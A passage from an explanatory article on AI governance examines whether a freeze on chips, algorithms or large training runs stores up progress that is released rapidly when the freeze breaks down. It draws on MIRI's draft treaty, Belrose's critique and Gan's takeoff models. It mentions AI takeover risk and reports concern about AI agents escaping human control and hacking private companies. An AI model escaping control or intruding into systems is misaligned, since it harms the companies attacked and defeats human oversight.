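# Stored-up progress and rapid catch-up after a freeze on chips or AI research breaks down

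## What a freeze stops and what can build up behind it

Some researchers who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe propose halting its progress for years, until people know how to build it safely. Such a freeze would be an enforced halt to progress in computer chips, in the algorithms behind AI, in large training runs, or in several of these. It would break down if it ended before serving its purpose, for example because a government repealed it, a treaty lapsed, or a country cheated. Many writers on AI expect a rush to follow, in which developers use within months everything the freeze held back, so that AI advances faster than it would have without the freeze. Others expect a slow recovery, because factories will have closed and engineers and research teams will have moved to other work.

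The kind of freeze matters a lot to this dispute. A ban on large training runs leaves chip factories running at full speed, while a ban on making chips shuts them.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numerical settings. Developers produce these settings through training, a long computation that adjusts them until the system's output fits a large body of data. Inference is the later work of answering users' requests.

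Both activities take compute. The term can mean the chips, data centres and electricity, or the number of calculations these perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. This growth came partly from faster chips and partly from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

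Algorithms are the other input. Better network designs, training procedures and ways of preparing data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate by Ho and co-authors, say the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. Progress is uneven, though. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone cut the number by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the average rate.

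Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A training run with ten times the FLOP and methods three times as efficient therefore counts as thirty times larger. At the rates just given, effective compute would grow twelve to fifteen times a year. Both estimates date from 2024, so they indicate the size of the trend but can't establish the pace in 2026. Because FLOP and efficiency multiply, AI would keep improving through one if growth in the other stopped.

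### Chips, known methods and advances nobody has made

Warnings about "suppressed progress" run together things that behave quite differently once a freeze ends.

Hardware overhang, also called compute overhang, is computing power that exists, or that a developer can buy immediately, beyond what is used to train current AI systems. It also includes chips that run finished models, because their owner can switch them to training as soon as the law permits. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, as Scher and colleagues point out, so chips with slow links would first need new cabling.

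Algorithmic overhang is the set of known methods that would make AI more capable but that developers do not use, for example because a law forbids it. A laboratory might test a technique on a tiny model, see that it works and set it aside. It is hard to say how much these unused methods would help once the law was repealed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a discussion of whether limits on training lead to faster progress later, points out that some algorithmic improvements appear, or become the best choice, only at large scale.

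Forgone progress consists of the advances people would have made without the freeze but did not. Once the ban is lifted, somebody still has to do that work with whatever staff and equipment remain. AI Impacts likewise says an overhang exists only to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they had permission.

How much progress builds up during a freeze depends on what the freeze stops. Suppose it stops large training runs for three years, while chips in use quadruple each year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. On the day the freeze ends, a developer could have 4³ × 3³ = 64 × 27 = 1,728 times the effective compute of the last permitted run. If the freeze had also stopped growth in chips and algorithms, all of that progress would be forgone instead of stored up. The figure of 1,728 is a high estimate because it assumes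 that firms keep buying chips at the old pace even though they can't use them for large training runs, and that every method that works in a small test also works in a giant run.

### Four freezes compared

The table below assumes that enforcement works and that whatever the freeze leaves alone goes on as before.

| Freeze | Hardware overhang | Algorithmic overhang | Forgone progress |
|---|---|---|---|
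| Training runs only | Grows: new and better chips arrive, and nobody may use them for large runs | Grows: researchers find methods in small experiments and cannot apply them at scale | Grows slowly: the lessons that only large runs teach |
| Algorithms only | Level at first, because developers put new chips into larger runs with old methods; grows if such runs stop paying | Level: the stock of known, unused methods stays as it was when the ban began | Grows: methods nobody has discovered |
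| Chip production and improvement only | Shrinks: chips wear out and nobody replaces them | Roughly level: developers apply what fits the chips they have; methods that need more compute wait | Grows: chips nobody designed or built, and any algorithms that depended on them |
| Chips and algorithms together | Shrinks, as above | Level, or shrinks if the people who know the methods leave the field | Grows fastest, on both sides |

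The hardware cell for a chip freeze depends on whether the freeze stops chip production or only better designs. If factories keep making the last permitted chip, performance per chip stays the same but the number of chips rises. If the law also limits training, an overhang still builds up.

The other uncertain cell is forgone progress under a freeze on chips alone, since researchers need chips for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more chips. By contrast, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier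 AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though caps 10 to 100 times below the hardware and calculations that went into frontier models in 2025 might.

If compute is the bottleneck for software progress, a chip freeze also holds back most of that progress, and both chips and software have to start advancing again after the freeze breaks down. If it is not, developers keep improving their methods during the freeze while working on ageing machines. New chips could then run much more efficient software, but they would have to be built first.

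### How "overhang" moved from takeoff to pauses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea of an overhang widely known in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He was writing about how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period now often called takeoff, and not about bans. He proposed that the speed of improvement equals the effort and skill applied to the system ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Hardware was one area where resistance might be low. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his point that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines.

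Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling according to Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and denser chips, while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, there is already a huge stock of cheap hardware, so people can copy the first human-level AI across it until AIs outnumber humans. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term in the same sense and adds the alternative, in which the software comes while hardware is still expensive and the first powerful AI stays rare because few can pay for it.

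The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* questions whether overhangs make a fast takeoff likely, because they have probably been used up already and each can happen only once. This objection has some force against the original argument, since developers who are free to buy chips tend to use them. It applies less to a freeze on training, which would create a new gap between the chips people own and the chips they are allowed to use.

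Debates about pauses have since used the word in that sense. In Bostrom's story, progress is held up by a missing idea, and nobody has decided to hold anything back. The later worry is that developers who were denied permission will carry out a sudden series of much larger training runs once the restriction ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. It also notes that Bostrom himself now lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

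Both stories assume that chip production continues, and the argument is much weaker if it stops. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory can catch up after a pause because compute grows while it waits. Without that growth, the laboratory cannot catch up, and the pause only extends the time spent at the level of risk that existing systems already pose. AI Impacts similarly argues that overhang clearly does not apply to measures that raise the cost of compute. A hardware freeze is an extreme case of such a measure.

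Some overhang can survive even so. If a freeze covers training as well as chips, the machines that existed on its first day remain, except those that have failed, and a developer could return to roughly the old scale of training soon after a breakdown. But the surviving machines limit this overhang, and the limit falls every year the freeze lasts, whereas the usual worry is that the danger grows the longer a freeze holds. The open question for a hardware freeze is how quickly people can remake chips and factories they no longer have, and the original overhang argument gives no way to answer it.

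### Two proposals

In 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern published *Slowing Moore's Law*, which considers how a world authority might delay whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. Estimates of the computing power required range from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second, so its arrival depends on continued progress in chips. Gwern proposes slowing that progress by regulating chip factories.

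The case rests on how few chipmakers there are. Gwern counts fewer than 14 companies behind most of the world's chip manufacturing, and cites a 2012 survey that found about 20 manufacturers able to make chips at the older 130-nanometre scale but only 5 at 22 or 20 nanometres, then the newest. A plant that cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 cost about $5 billion by 2010. Gwern argues that such plants are within reach of governments but not of terrorists. He also argues that economies of scale are too strong for regulation to drive the industry into many small workshops, and that any attempt to move production there would itself raise prices and slow progress.

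*Slowing Moore's Law* also distinguishes two ways to slow chip progress. An authority could end research, in which case existing factories would become slightly more efficient and then stop improving. Or it could leave research alone and remove the factories, which would make the knowledge "sterile" because workers would have to make every chip by hand in small batches. After a breakdown, a ban on research would leave working factories but no new ideas, while the removal of factories would leave designs that nobody could produce at a reasonable price.

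Gwern does not claim that the plan is desirable, and concedes that slower growth kills people too. Slower hardware progress also makes it more likely that AI built from clever algorithms arrives before brain emulation, which is a complication for anyone who fears AI more.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to be fatal, published a far more detailed plan in November 2025. This is the draft by Scher and colechers for an agreement led by the United States and China, with the aim of halting progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It could last for decades. Its main provisions are these:

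- Governments would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly below the scale of near-frontier models in August 2025. They would also prohibit further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, since nobody can recall models whose settings are already public. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Owners of chip clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to place them in declared facilities under inspection. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, which makes cheating below the line impractical.
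- Governments would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research on training spread across many sites, and research on better AI chips and ways of making them.

MIRI researchers call the research ban unfortunate but necessary. At the historical rate of progress, each year of unrestricted research would make the cluster that inspectors have to find three times smaller. After five years at that rate, a cluster 243 times smaller would do the same job, and eventually consumer computers might suffice.

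The plan does not fit any single row of the table. It stops training runs, algorithmic research and the improvement of chips, but lets factories keep making existing designs under supervision, because those chips are useful for running permitted AI. Hardware overhang could therefore grow as chips accumulate, though their quality would not improve. To prevent a stockpile that a country could use after leaving the agreement, the draft lets the governing council cap annual production at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows modest expansion.

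Scher and colleagues considered a harsher version in which governments would decommission the existing chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers judged that close monitoring made this sacrifice unnecessary, but that judgment depends heavily on the monitoring continuing to work.

### How a freeze can break down

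A freeze can fail in several ways, some of them quiet:

- It expires. The law has an end date and the government does not renew it, one of the routes that AI Impacts lists for a cap on training compute.
- The government repeals it, because attitudes to AI have changed or because a rival country appears to be pulling ahead. The shock of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 is the usual comparison.
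- A court strikes it down.
- A party withdraws openly. A sister text to MIRI's draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a state leave on twelve months' notice. Its notes recall that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles for an unlimited time. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty.
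- Someone violates it in secret, or builds AI in a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects and outside countries as the main threats. They add that leaders who suspect such a project may have to weigh it against tearing up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.
- Technical progress hollows it out. The limits stay in force, but algorithms improve until a permitted training run produces a dangerous system.

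AI Impacts also lists a freeze that ends because a condition written into it has been met. The end is orderly if the condition was a good one, but the freeze has broken down if the condition was formally met while the danger remained.

What is released depends on how the freeze ends. Repeal frees every developer at once to use all the chips and methods that have accumulated, while a secret project has only the chips it managed to hide. AI Impacts argues that rapid progress follows only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can largely regain the level they would have reached without it. If the ceiling rose gradually, developers would use up the same overhang in small steps.

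Drafters have the most room to decide in advance what a country takes with it when that country leaves by withdrawing. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a state must first hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. A state that complied would start racing with almost no hardware, so a state that planned to race would have a strong reason to ignore the clause. In that case, the draft says other parties could sabotage or destroy the facilities.

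## The argument that a freeze stores up danger, and the replies

Some people who worry about dangerous AI still oppose a freeze, because they expect its collapse to do more harm than the delay did good. One of the fullest statements of this view is Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for an online debate on halting AI development. The argument has four premises:

1. While the freeze lasts, chips and methods go on accumulating.
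2. When it breaks down, developers put all of them to use at once.
3. Rapid progress is more dangerous than the same progress spread over years.
4. Safety research done during the freeze does not make up for the extra danger.

If all four premises hold, a freeze that breaks down leaves people worse off than no freeze. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a reply written in August 2023, separates this conclusion from a milder one, that overhang makes a pause less helpful than it first appears. The milder conclusion does not need the fourth premise and is much easier to accept.

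The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Belrose puts it on advocates of a pause, since governments do not halt most new technologies. The reply puts it on the critics, arguing that delay is the first-order effect of a freeze and overhang a second-order one, so a claim that overhang outweighs delay needs detailed support.

### Chips and methods go on accumulating

Belrose expects any realistic freeze to exclude chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI, also go into consumer electronics and scientific computers, so a ban on improving them would meet more opposition than a ban on AI research. She assumes that GPU price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, keeps doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year freeze, and 256 times as much after twenty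 years. Existing models would improve too, since cheaper computing lets a language model try out many ideas and check its own work.

The main reply is that a pause on large training runs would also reduce demand for what those runs need. According to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, investment in chip research, chip factories and the tools for running huge training jobs would fall, and fewer people would enter the field. As a result, fewer chips, tools and researchers would be available when the pause ended than earlier trends suggest. The author concedes that a sharp jump in progress would be much less surprising if a freeze held back only one input while everything else continued at the same speed.

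As evidence, the author cites the shortage of AI chips at the time of writing. A commenter under the post thinks the shortage supports the opposite conclusion. If AI is now limited by scarce chips, three years in which chips improve and pile up would remove that limit and make the spike afterwards larger. The commenter estimates that three new generations of GPU, each four times as good as the last, would make a given budget go 64 times as far. Better algorithms would contribute at least another factor of 64, for a combined factor of 4,096. If the largest developers were also willing to double their spending each year, that would multiply the result by eight, to about 32,000.

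These figures are too high to rely on. The fourfold gain comes from comparing how well two gaming cards run finished models, and the calculation assumes three more such gains in three years. At Belrose's rate, the same money would buy only 2.3 times as much compute after three years. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, the rate used in the previous section, effective compute for the same money would grow about 62 times, which is still a large jump but a small fraction of 4,096.

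The commenter's basic objection holds despite the bad arithmetic. The author answers that chipmakers were cautious about expanding even during a boom, so they would be more cautious if their largest customers cut orders. The commenter replies that factories take time to build whatever the demand, that Nvidia, the dominant seller, has a monopolist's reason to keep supply short, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising.

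Who is right depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from work on better models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an illustrative breakdown in which a company spends 64% of its compute on research to make AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. If real companies look like this, a halt to that research would remove most of their reason to buy chips, unless customer use grew enough to replace it. The investment firm Invesco expects such growth. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, a market commentary on the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, it says a slowdown would threaten one of the two sources of growth in compute use, but total demand would still rise because today's best capabilities will get cheaper and more people will use them. However, Invesco was considering a voluntary slowdown that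 it doubted would amount to much, and an enforced halt lasting years could frighten investors far more.

The first premise also depends on the length of the freeze. Another commenter points out that chipmakers' existing commitments would keep their research budgets up for a few years, and that people would stay out of the field only if they expected a halt of five years or more. So the premise is strongest for a short freeze on training runs. It is false for hardware under a freeze on chip production, whatever happens to demand.

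The argument holds more widely for algorithms. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor and prevent than access to compute. So even under a freeze on both chips and algorithms, a secret project may have better methods each year, if it can get them.

### A breakdown releases everything at once

Belrose gives several reasons to expect a freeze to end abruptly rather than on a careful timetable. She assumes that some countries stay outside it and keep advancing, which limits how long the others can maintain it. Training hardware gets cheaper and smaller, so enforcement gets harder every year. She also expects the question of when to lift the restrictions to become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research.

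How much lost ground developers would then regain is a separate question. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and laboratories return to it as soon as the law allows. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where.

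One reason to doubt the first model is that laboratories learn from experience. A training run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would go better for a laboratory that had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year earlier, because large runs bring problems that small ones do not. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. The answer would show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from what people learned in between, but nobody did such a run. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that if each step needs the result of the one before, large parts of an overhang may take nearly as long to work through after a pause as they would have without one.

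AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models speed up research, bring in revenue for larger training runs, attract investors and staff, and generate useful data through their users. AI Impacts concludes that full catch-up is less realistic because a freeze interrupts these feedback loops. A freeze on training runs alone interrupts them only partly, because companies can keep selling their existing models.

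The use of AI to do AI research has also become more important since AI Impacts wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI expects such research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. If so, a freeze would hold back more progress than before. After the freeze broke down, however, a laboratory with many chips could use them to run AI researchers, and might make up lost experience much faster than human staff would.

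This premise therefore depends on the kind of freeze as much as the first does. One commenter who accepts the author's reasoning for a thorough halt to AI research thinks that capping only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, and that such a cap is the only restriction anyone is likely to achieve.

AI Impacts warns that a cap also uses up the leaders' head start, because followers can keep improving until they reach the ceiling. Smaller companies fear the opposite. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger and hurt smaller firms* (2026), a report on the website of the Michigan public broadcaster WKAR, quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models. He puts the institute's model about six months behind the best and fears that an industry-wide freeze would lock in that gap. The two fears concern different kinds of freeze. A halt to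 all further development would preserve the ranking, but a ceiling on training runs lets followers catch up, so more developers would start the race together after a breakdown.

### Ceilings that rise gradually

AI Impacts advises drafters to decide in advance what follows a ceiling on training compute. It prefers raising the ceiling gradually, or requiring safety tests for large training runs, to simply ending the ceiling. Belrose agrees that a gradual phase-out would shrink the overhang but says it cannot eliminate it, because the hardware that developers may legally use would still improve faster than it would have without the freeze.

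Suppose that chip stocks double every year and that a three-year freeze has left them eight times larger than the law lets anyone use. If the legal ceiling then doubles every four months, it catches up with the stock after a year and a half. During that time the largest permitted run grows eightfold each year, up from twofold before the freeze. If the ceiling doubles only once a year, growth returns to its earlier rate, but the eightfold gap never closes, and anyone who breaks the rules can exploit it.

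A rising ceiling also works only while somebody enforces it. It helps when a government ends a freeze on purpose, but it does nothing about secret violations, and a court ruling or treaty withdrawal could end the timetable along with the freeze.

Matthew Barnett thinks that if governments foresee AI leaping ahead when a freeze ends, they may keep extending it or lift it very slowly. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. On his view, overhang makes a long freeze more likely. Each extension also adds to the overhang, so an eventual breakdown would cause a larger jump.

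### A three-year freeze in numbers

A hypothetical laboratory owns 100,000 chips when a freeze begins. It has used half of them for its largest training run and uses the rest to answer users' requests. Three years later the freeze breaks down, and the laboratory again uses half its chips for one run of the same length.

The table compares three scenarios. In the first, the freeze covers only training runs, and the laboratory's stock of chips doubles every year. In the second, the laboratory buys just enough chips to replace those that fail. In the third, chip production has stopped and 10% of the remaining chips fail each year. The doubling and the 10% failure rate are illustrative assumptions.

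| Stock of chips during the freeze | Chips on the first day afterwards | Largest run compared with the last one before the freeze | Effective compute of that run if methods also became three times as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 800,000 | 8 times | 216 times |
| Stands still | 100,000 | the same | 27 times |
| Shrinks by 10% a year | 72,900 | 0.73 times | about 20 times |

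The last column applies only if research on algorithms continued, and it is a high estimate, like the figure of 1,728 in the previous section. In a freeze that stopped both chips and algorithms, the laboratory would restart at 0.73 times its old scale. It could still set a record by using all 72,900 chips for training and none for customers, which would allow a run 1.46 times as large as the old one.

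How a laboratory recovers depends on how its stock of chips changed during the freeze. If the stock doubled every year, the laboratory already has the chips it would have had without a freeze, and its next training run can be eight times larger than its last. This sudden jump would still take as long as a training run, and the laboratory would miss what it would have learned from the intermediate runs.

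If the laboratory's stock of chips did not grow during the freeze, it has no unused hardware to draw on afterward, and it has an eighth of the chips it would otherwise own. To return to the old trend within two years, it would need 3.2 million chips, which means multiplying its stock by about 5.7 in each of those years. Growth that fast would be temporary, and it would require factories that can supply the chips. If they can only double the stock each year, as before, the laboratory stays permanently three years behind, and the only effect of the freeze is that delay.

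A shrinking stock makes catching up harder. To regain the trend in two years, the laboratory would have to multiply its number of chips by about 6.6 each year while chipmakers were restarting idle production lines. If the factories had to be rebuilt first, the delay could be longer than the freeze.

### Rapid progress is more dangerous than steady progress

According to Belrose, almost all of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) comes from fast takeoff. Developers find faults in a system by observing it, correcting it and observing it again. When each model is only slightly stronger than the last, they have time to do this and can use well-tested older models to help check the new one. After a large jump, the new system might be smarter than all the AIs they trust combined, and they might not get a second chance to fix a mistake.

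Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used similar reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that the safest course was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI generally smarter than humans, to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang". The sentence does not mention bans, but it implies that a long freeze on training would be risky, since AGI would then arrive when chips were plentiful. The argument does not support making more chips, which would enlarge the stock available to the first AGI.

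The version of the same essay on OpenAI's website says that it will probably be important for developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures. Altman seems to think such a juncture has come closer. In February 2026 he said progress inside the leading laboratories was faster than he had anticipated, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026), and by September WKAR listed him among executives who support slowing down. The Decoder reports that he and his colleague Jakub Pachocki have proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed. These positions are compatible with what he wrote in 2023, but they make him an awkward authority to cite against all slowdowns.

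*Against "argument from overhang risk"* accepts, for the sake of argument, that steady progress is better than a jump, and examines how harmful a jump would be. In one scenario, AI gains one point of capability per year for ten years. In another, a freeze holds it at zero for nine years, and it gains all ten points in the tenth. If danger begins at ten points, it arrives at the same time in both scenarios, and the freeze only takes away years of work with intermediate systems. If danger begins at two points, it arrives after two years without the freeze and after a little more than nine with it, so the freeze delays danger by about seven years even though AI catches up fully.

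Nobody knows what level of AI would be dangerous, so the value of a freeze depends partly on how soon dangerous AI would have come without it. The author likewise concludes that the less likely superhuman AI is within the next few years, the less a freeze of that length can gain.

The author also doubts that developers could use up the overhang within months or perhaps a year. This matters because many people who fear overhang think researchers will learn most about safety in the last year or two before superhuman AI, and a freeze would deprive them of that time only if developers caught up much faster than that. The author's view seems optimistic for a short freeze on training runs, since a laboratory that already had eight times the chips could begin a giant run the day the freeze ended. It is far more plausible for a freeze on chip production, after which the laboratory would have to wait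 for the hardware.

Belrose's essay also gives a further reason to doubt that an overhang would be so dangerous. She argues that fast takeoff is unlikely by default because AI capabilities follow a power law in training compute, so returns diminish fairly sharply. If they do, an overhang of a given size also adds less capability. For illustration, if each doubling of compute removed 5% of a model's errors, an eightfold increase (three doublings) would leave about 86% of them. Small reductions in error can still bring large gains in what a model can do, and an overhang of better algorithms would add to the effect of the chips. Even so, the factors of 16 and 256 in Belrose's essay measure hardware, and they overstate the increase in ability that would follow.

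### Whether safety work makes up for it

The fourth premise depends on what researchers can learn while the most capable systems stay as they are. Belrose is pessimistic about this because she thinks GPT-4 was already fairly well aligned, so a freeze at that level would have left researchers testing ideas on systems that no longer had the hard problems. She points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of natural pause. Alignment researchers then had no general AI system to experiment on and worked mainly on theory, and she regards most of the results as useless or misleading. She also thinks alignment research is almost inseparable from capabilities research, so banning one would stifle the other.

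The comparison with the years before 2020 has a weakness, because researchers would still have the systems that existed when the freeze began. The systems available in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, and WKAR reports concern in Washington about AI agents that escape human control and hack into private companies. Researchers could study such behaviour for years without training anything stronger. Belrose's objection is stronger against a freeze that also restricts research on algorithms, because a safety researcher might need official permission for experiments that could make AI more capable.

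Carlsmith argues that without restraint, developers may not have enough time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe, and humanity could be destroyed. Safety research takes time, even when AI systems do most of it. He says that opponents of restraint who accept that such cases are realistic are, in effect, planning to die in them. But he also lists overhang among the ways restraint can do net harm, because accumulated progress could hit a civilization that had not adapted to it.

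Society's adaptation to AI depends more on public release than safety research does. AI Impacts notes that laboratories could share unreleased models with safety researchers, who would learn much of what they need without a public release. Governments, employers and the public mostly learn from AI in widespread use, although alarming demonstrations might teach them something. A freeze that stopped deployment would therefore leave society less prepared for a breakdown than one that stopped only new training runs.

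Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up stronger, more durable rules. The chips would stay in place and be used for customers and safety research. In their illustration, the share of compute for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, so a company that abandoned the scheme could more than triple its compute for that research without buying new chips.

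### What argument alone cannot settle

Several of these disagreements are about quantities that someone could in principle measure: how far chip orders would fall if nobody could use the chips for larger training runs, how much worse a giant run turns out when a laboratory has skipped the intermediate sizes, and how fast factories could expand after years of little or no output.

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, AI Impacts searched history for evidence on whether extremely rapid growth would follow a pause. It acknowledged at the outset that nobody knows, and it doubted that a close parallel to a halt in training compute exists.

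The value of time for safety research is harder to measure. A freeze with rapid catch-up may give researchers three more years to work on today's models but a few months less with much stronger ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what they could learn in each period. Belrose thinks they would learn very little from the weaker systems. Someone who thinks they would learn a lot could accept every figure in the table above and still favour the freeze.

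## Formal models of progress after a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled much of this dispute mathematically. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models one laboratory that pauses work on stronger AI and then resumes. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a rival country that might cheat on a joint pause. In both papers new chips keep arriving throughout the pause, so the results describe a freeze on training or research. The equations would need changes to describe a freeze on chips.

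Gan chose most of the numbers or borrowed them from forecasters, so the equations can show which assumptions lead to rapid catch-up after a freeze, but not that a real freeze would end that way.

### How capability grows

Both papers cover the takeoff, here the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at practically every cognitive task. Capability, written F, runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at its end. It grows according to one equation:

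capability gained per month = φ(F) × (x × K)<sup>ε</sup>

K is the laboratory's total compute, and x is the share used for research on stronger AI. The productivity of that research, φ(F), rises with capability because better models help to build their successors. With the same research compute, progress is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. The exponent ε determines how strongly extra compute speeds up research.

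In the worked example, compute doubles every six months and ε is one half, so in a year compute quadruples but the speed of research only doubles. The laboratory spends half its compute on research into stronger AI, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. At full speed its takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes only the last three months.

The 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the power and the tenfold gain are assumptions. The doubling time has more evidence behind it, since the compute used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But developers were free to train what they liked during that period. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, which rules out the possibility, disputed earlier, that a freeze would reduce orders for chips.

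### Starting a year late

Suppose the laboratory waits twelve months at the start of the takeoff and then wants to follow the path it would have taken without the pause. At any stage u of that path, it would originally have had K(u) of compute and spent half of it on research. A year later it has four times as much at the same stage. To match the original research compute it needs a share x such that

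x × 4K(u) = ½ × K(u), so x = ⅛

After a one-year pause, an eighth of total compute does the research that half did before. Capability and research compute at each stage are the same as they would have been without the pause, so the growth equation gives the same speed and every milestone arrives exactly a year late. Each further six months of waiting halves the share of compute needed, which reaches 1/128 after three years.

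*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies this result to a planned pause. The laboratory spends the year on safety research, then retraces the old path with an eighth of its compute and puts the rest into more safety work. After a freeze breaks down, nobody holds the laboratory to an eighth. If it goes back to using half its compute this way, it has four times its original research compute, and its progress is twice as fast at first.

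Solving the growth equation for that case gives the number of months, u, that the takeoff lasts after a pause of δ months:

2<sup>u/12</sup> = 1 + (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1) / 2<sup>δ/12</sup>

For a one-year pause, u is 11.2 months instead of 18, so the takeoff ends 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. The laboratory makes up 6.8 of the 12 months it lost. This result falls between AI Impacts' two simple models, one with full catch-up and one with none.

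In this model, the takeoff after a three-year pause lasts only 3.6 months, but it ends 39.6 months after the pause began, compared with 18 months without a pause. A pause always delays the end of the takeoff, however much compute accumulates. But it also leaves the laboratory less time between milestones, and people who worry about overhang say the laboratory needs that time.

The speed of the takeoff after a pause depends heavily on the power ε. If the takeoff without a pause is held at 18 months, the takeoff after a one-year pause lasts 8.8 months when research speeds up in full proportion to compute (ε = 1) and 13.6 months when ε is one quarter. The equation also includes no minimum length for a training run and no penalty for a laboratory that skips the intermediate runs. Both omissions make the recovery too fast, most of all after a long pause.

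### Danger per month and danger per step

Rapid catch-up after a freeze is a reason to avoid the freeze only if it makes catastrophe more likely, so a formal model has to specify where the danger comes from. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), separate risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the same distinction. State hazard comes from keeping an AI model of a certain strength running, so it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger AI model, which may behave in unforeseen ways, so it adds up with each unit of capability gained, however long the move takes.

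Under this accounting, slowing down steadily is harmful if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory takes the same steps but spends longer at every level. In the paper, cutting the research share from 50% to 7.7% under this assumption raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarizes a related argument from an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner that humanity may be in a "time of perils", and that faster growth could shorten it and improve long-run survival even if it raises near-term risk.

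A pause differs from a steady slowdown because compute grows while the laboratory waits. It adds danger during the wait and removes some afterwards, since the laboratory then passes more quickly through the levels at which its models are most dangerous. The paper compares the two amounts directly:

change in danger = (length of pause × monthly state hazard of the paused model) − (state hazard avoided later by spending less time at each level)

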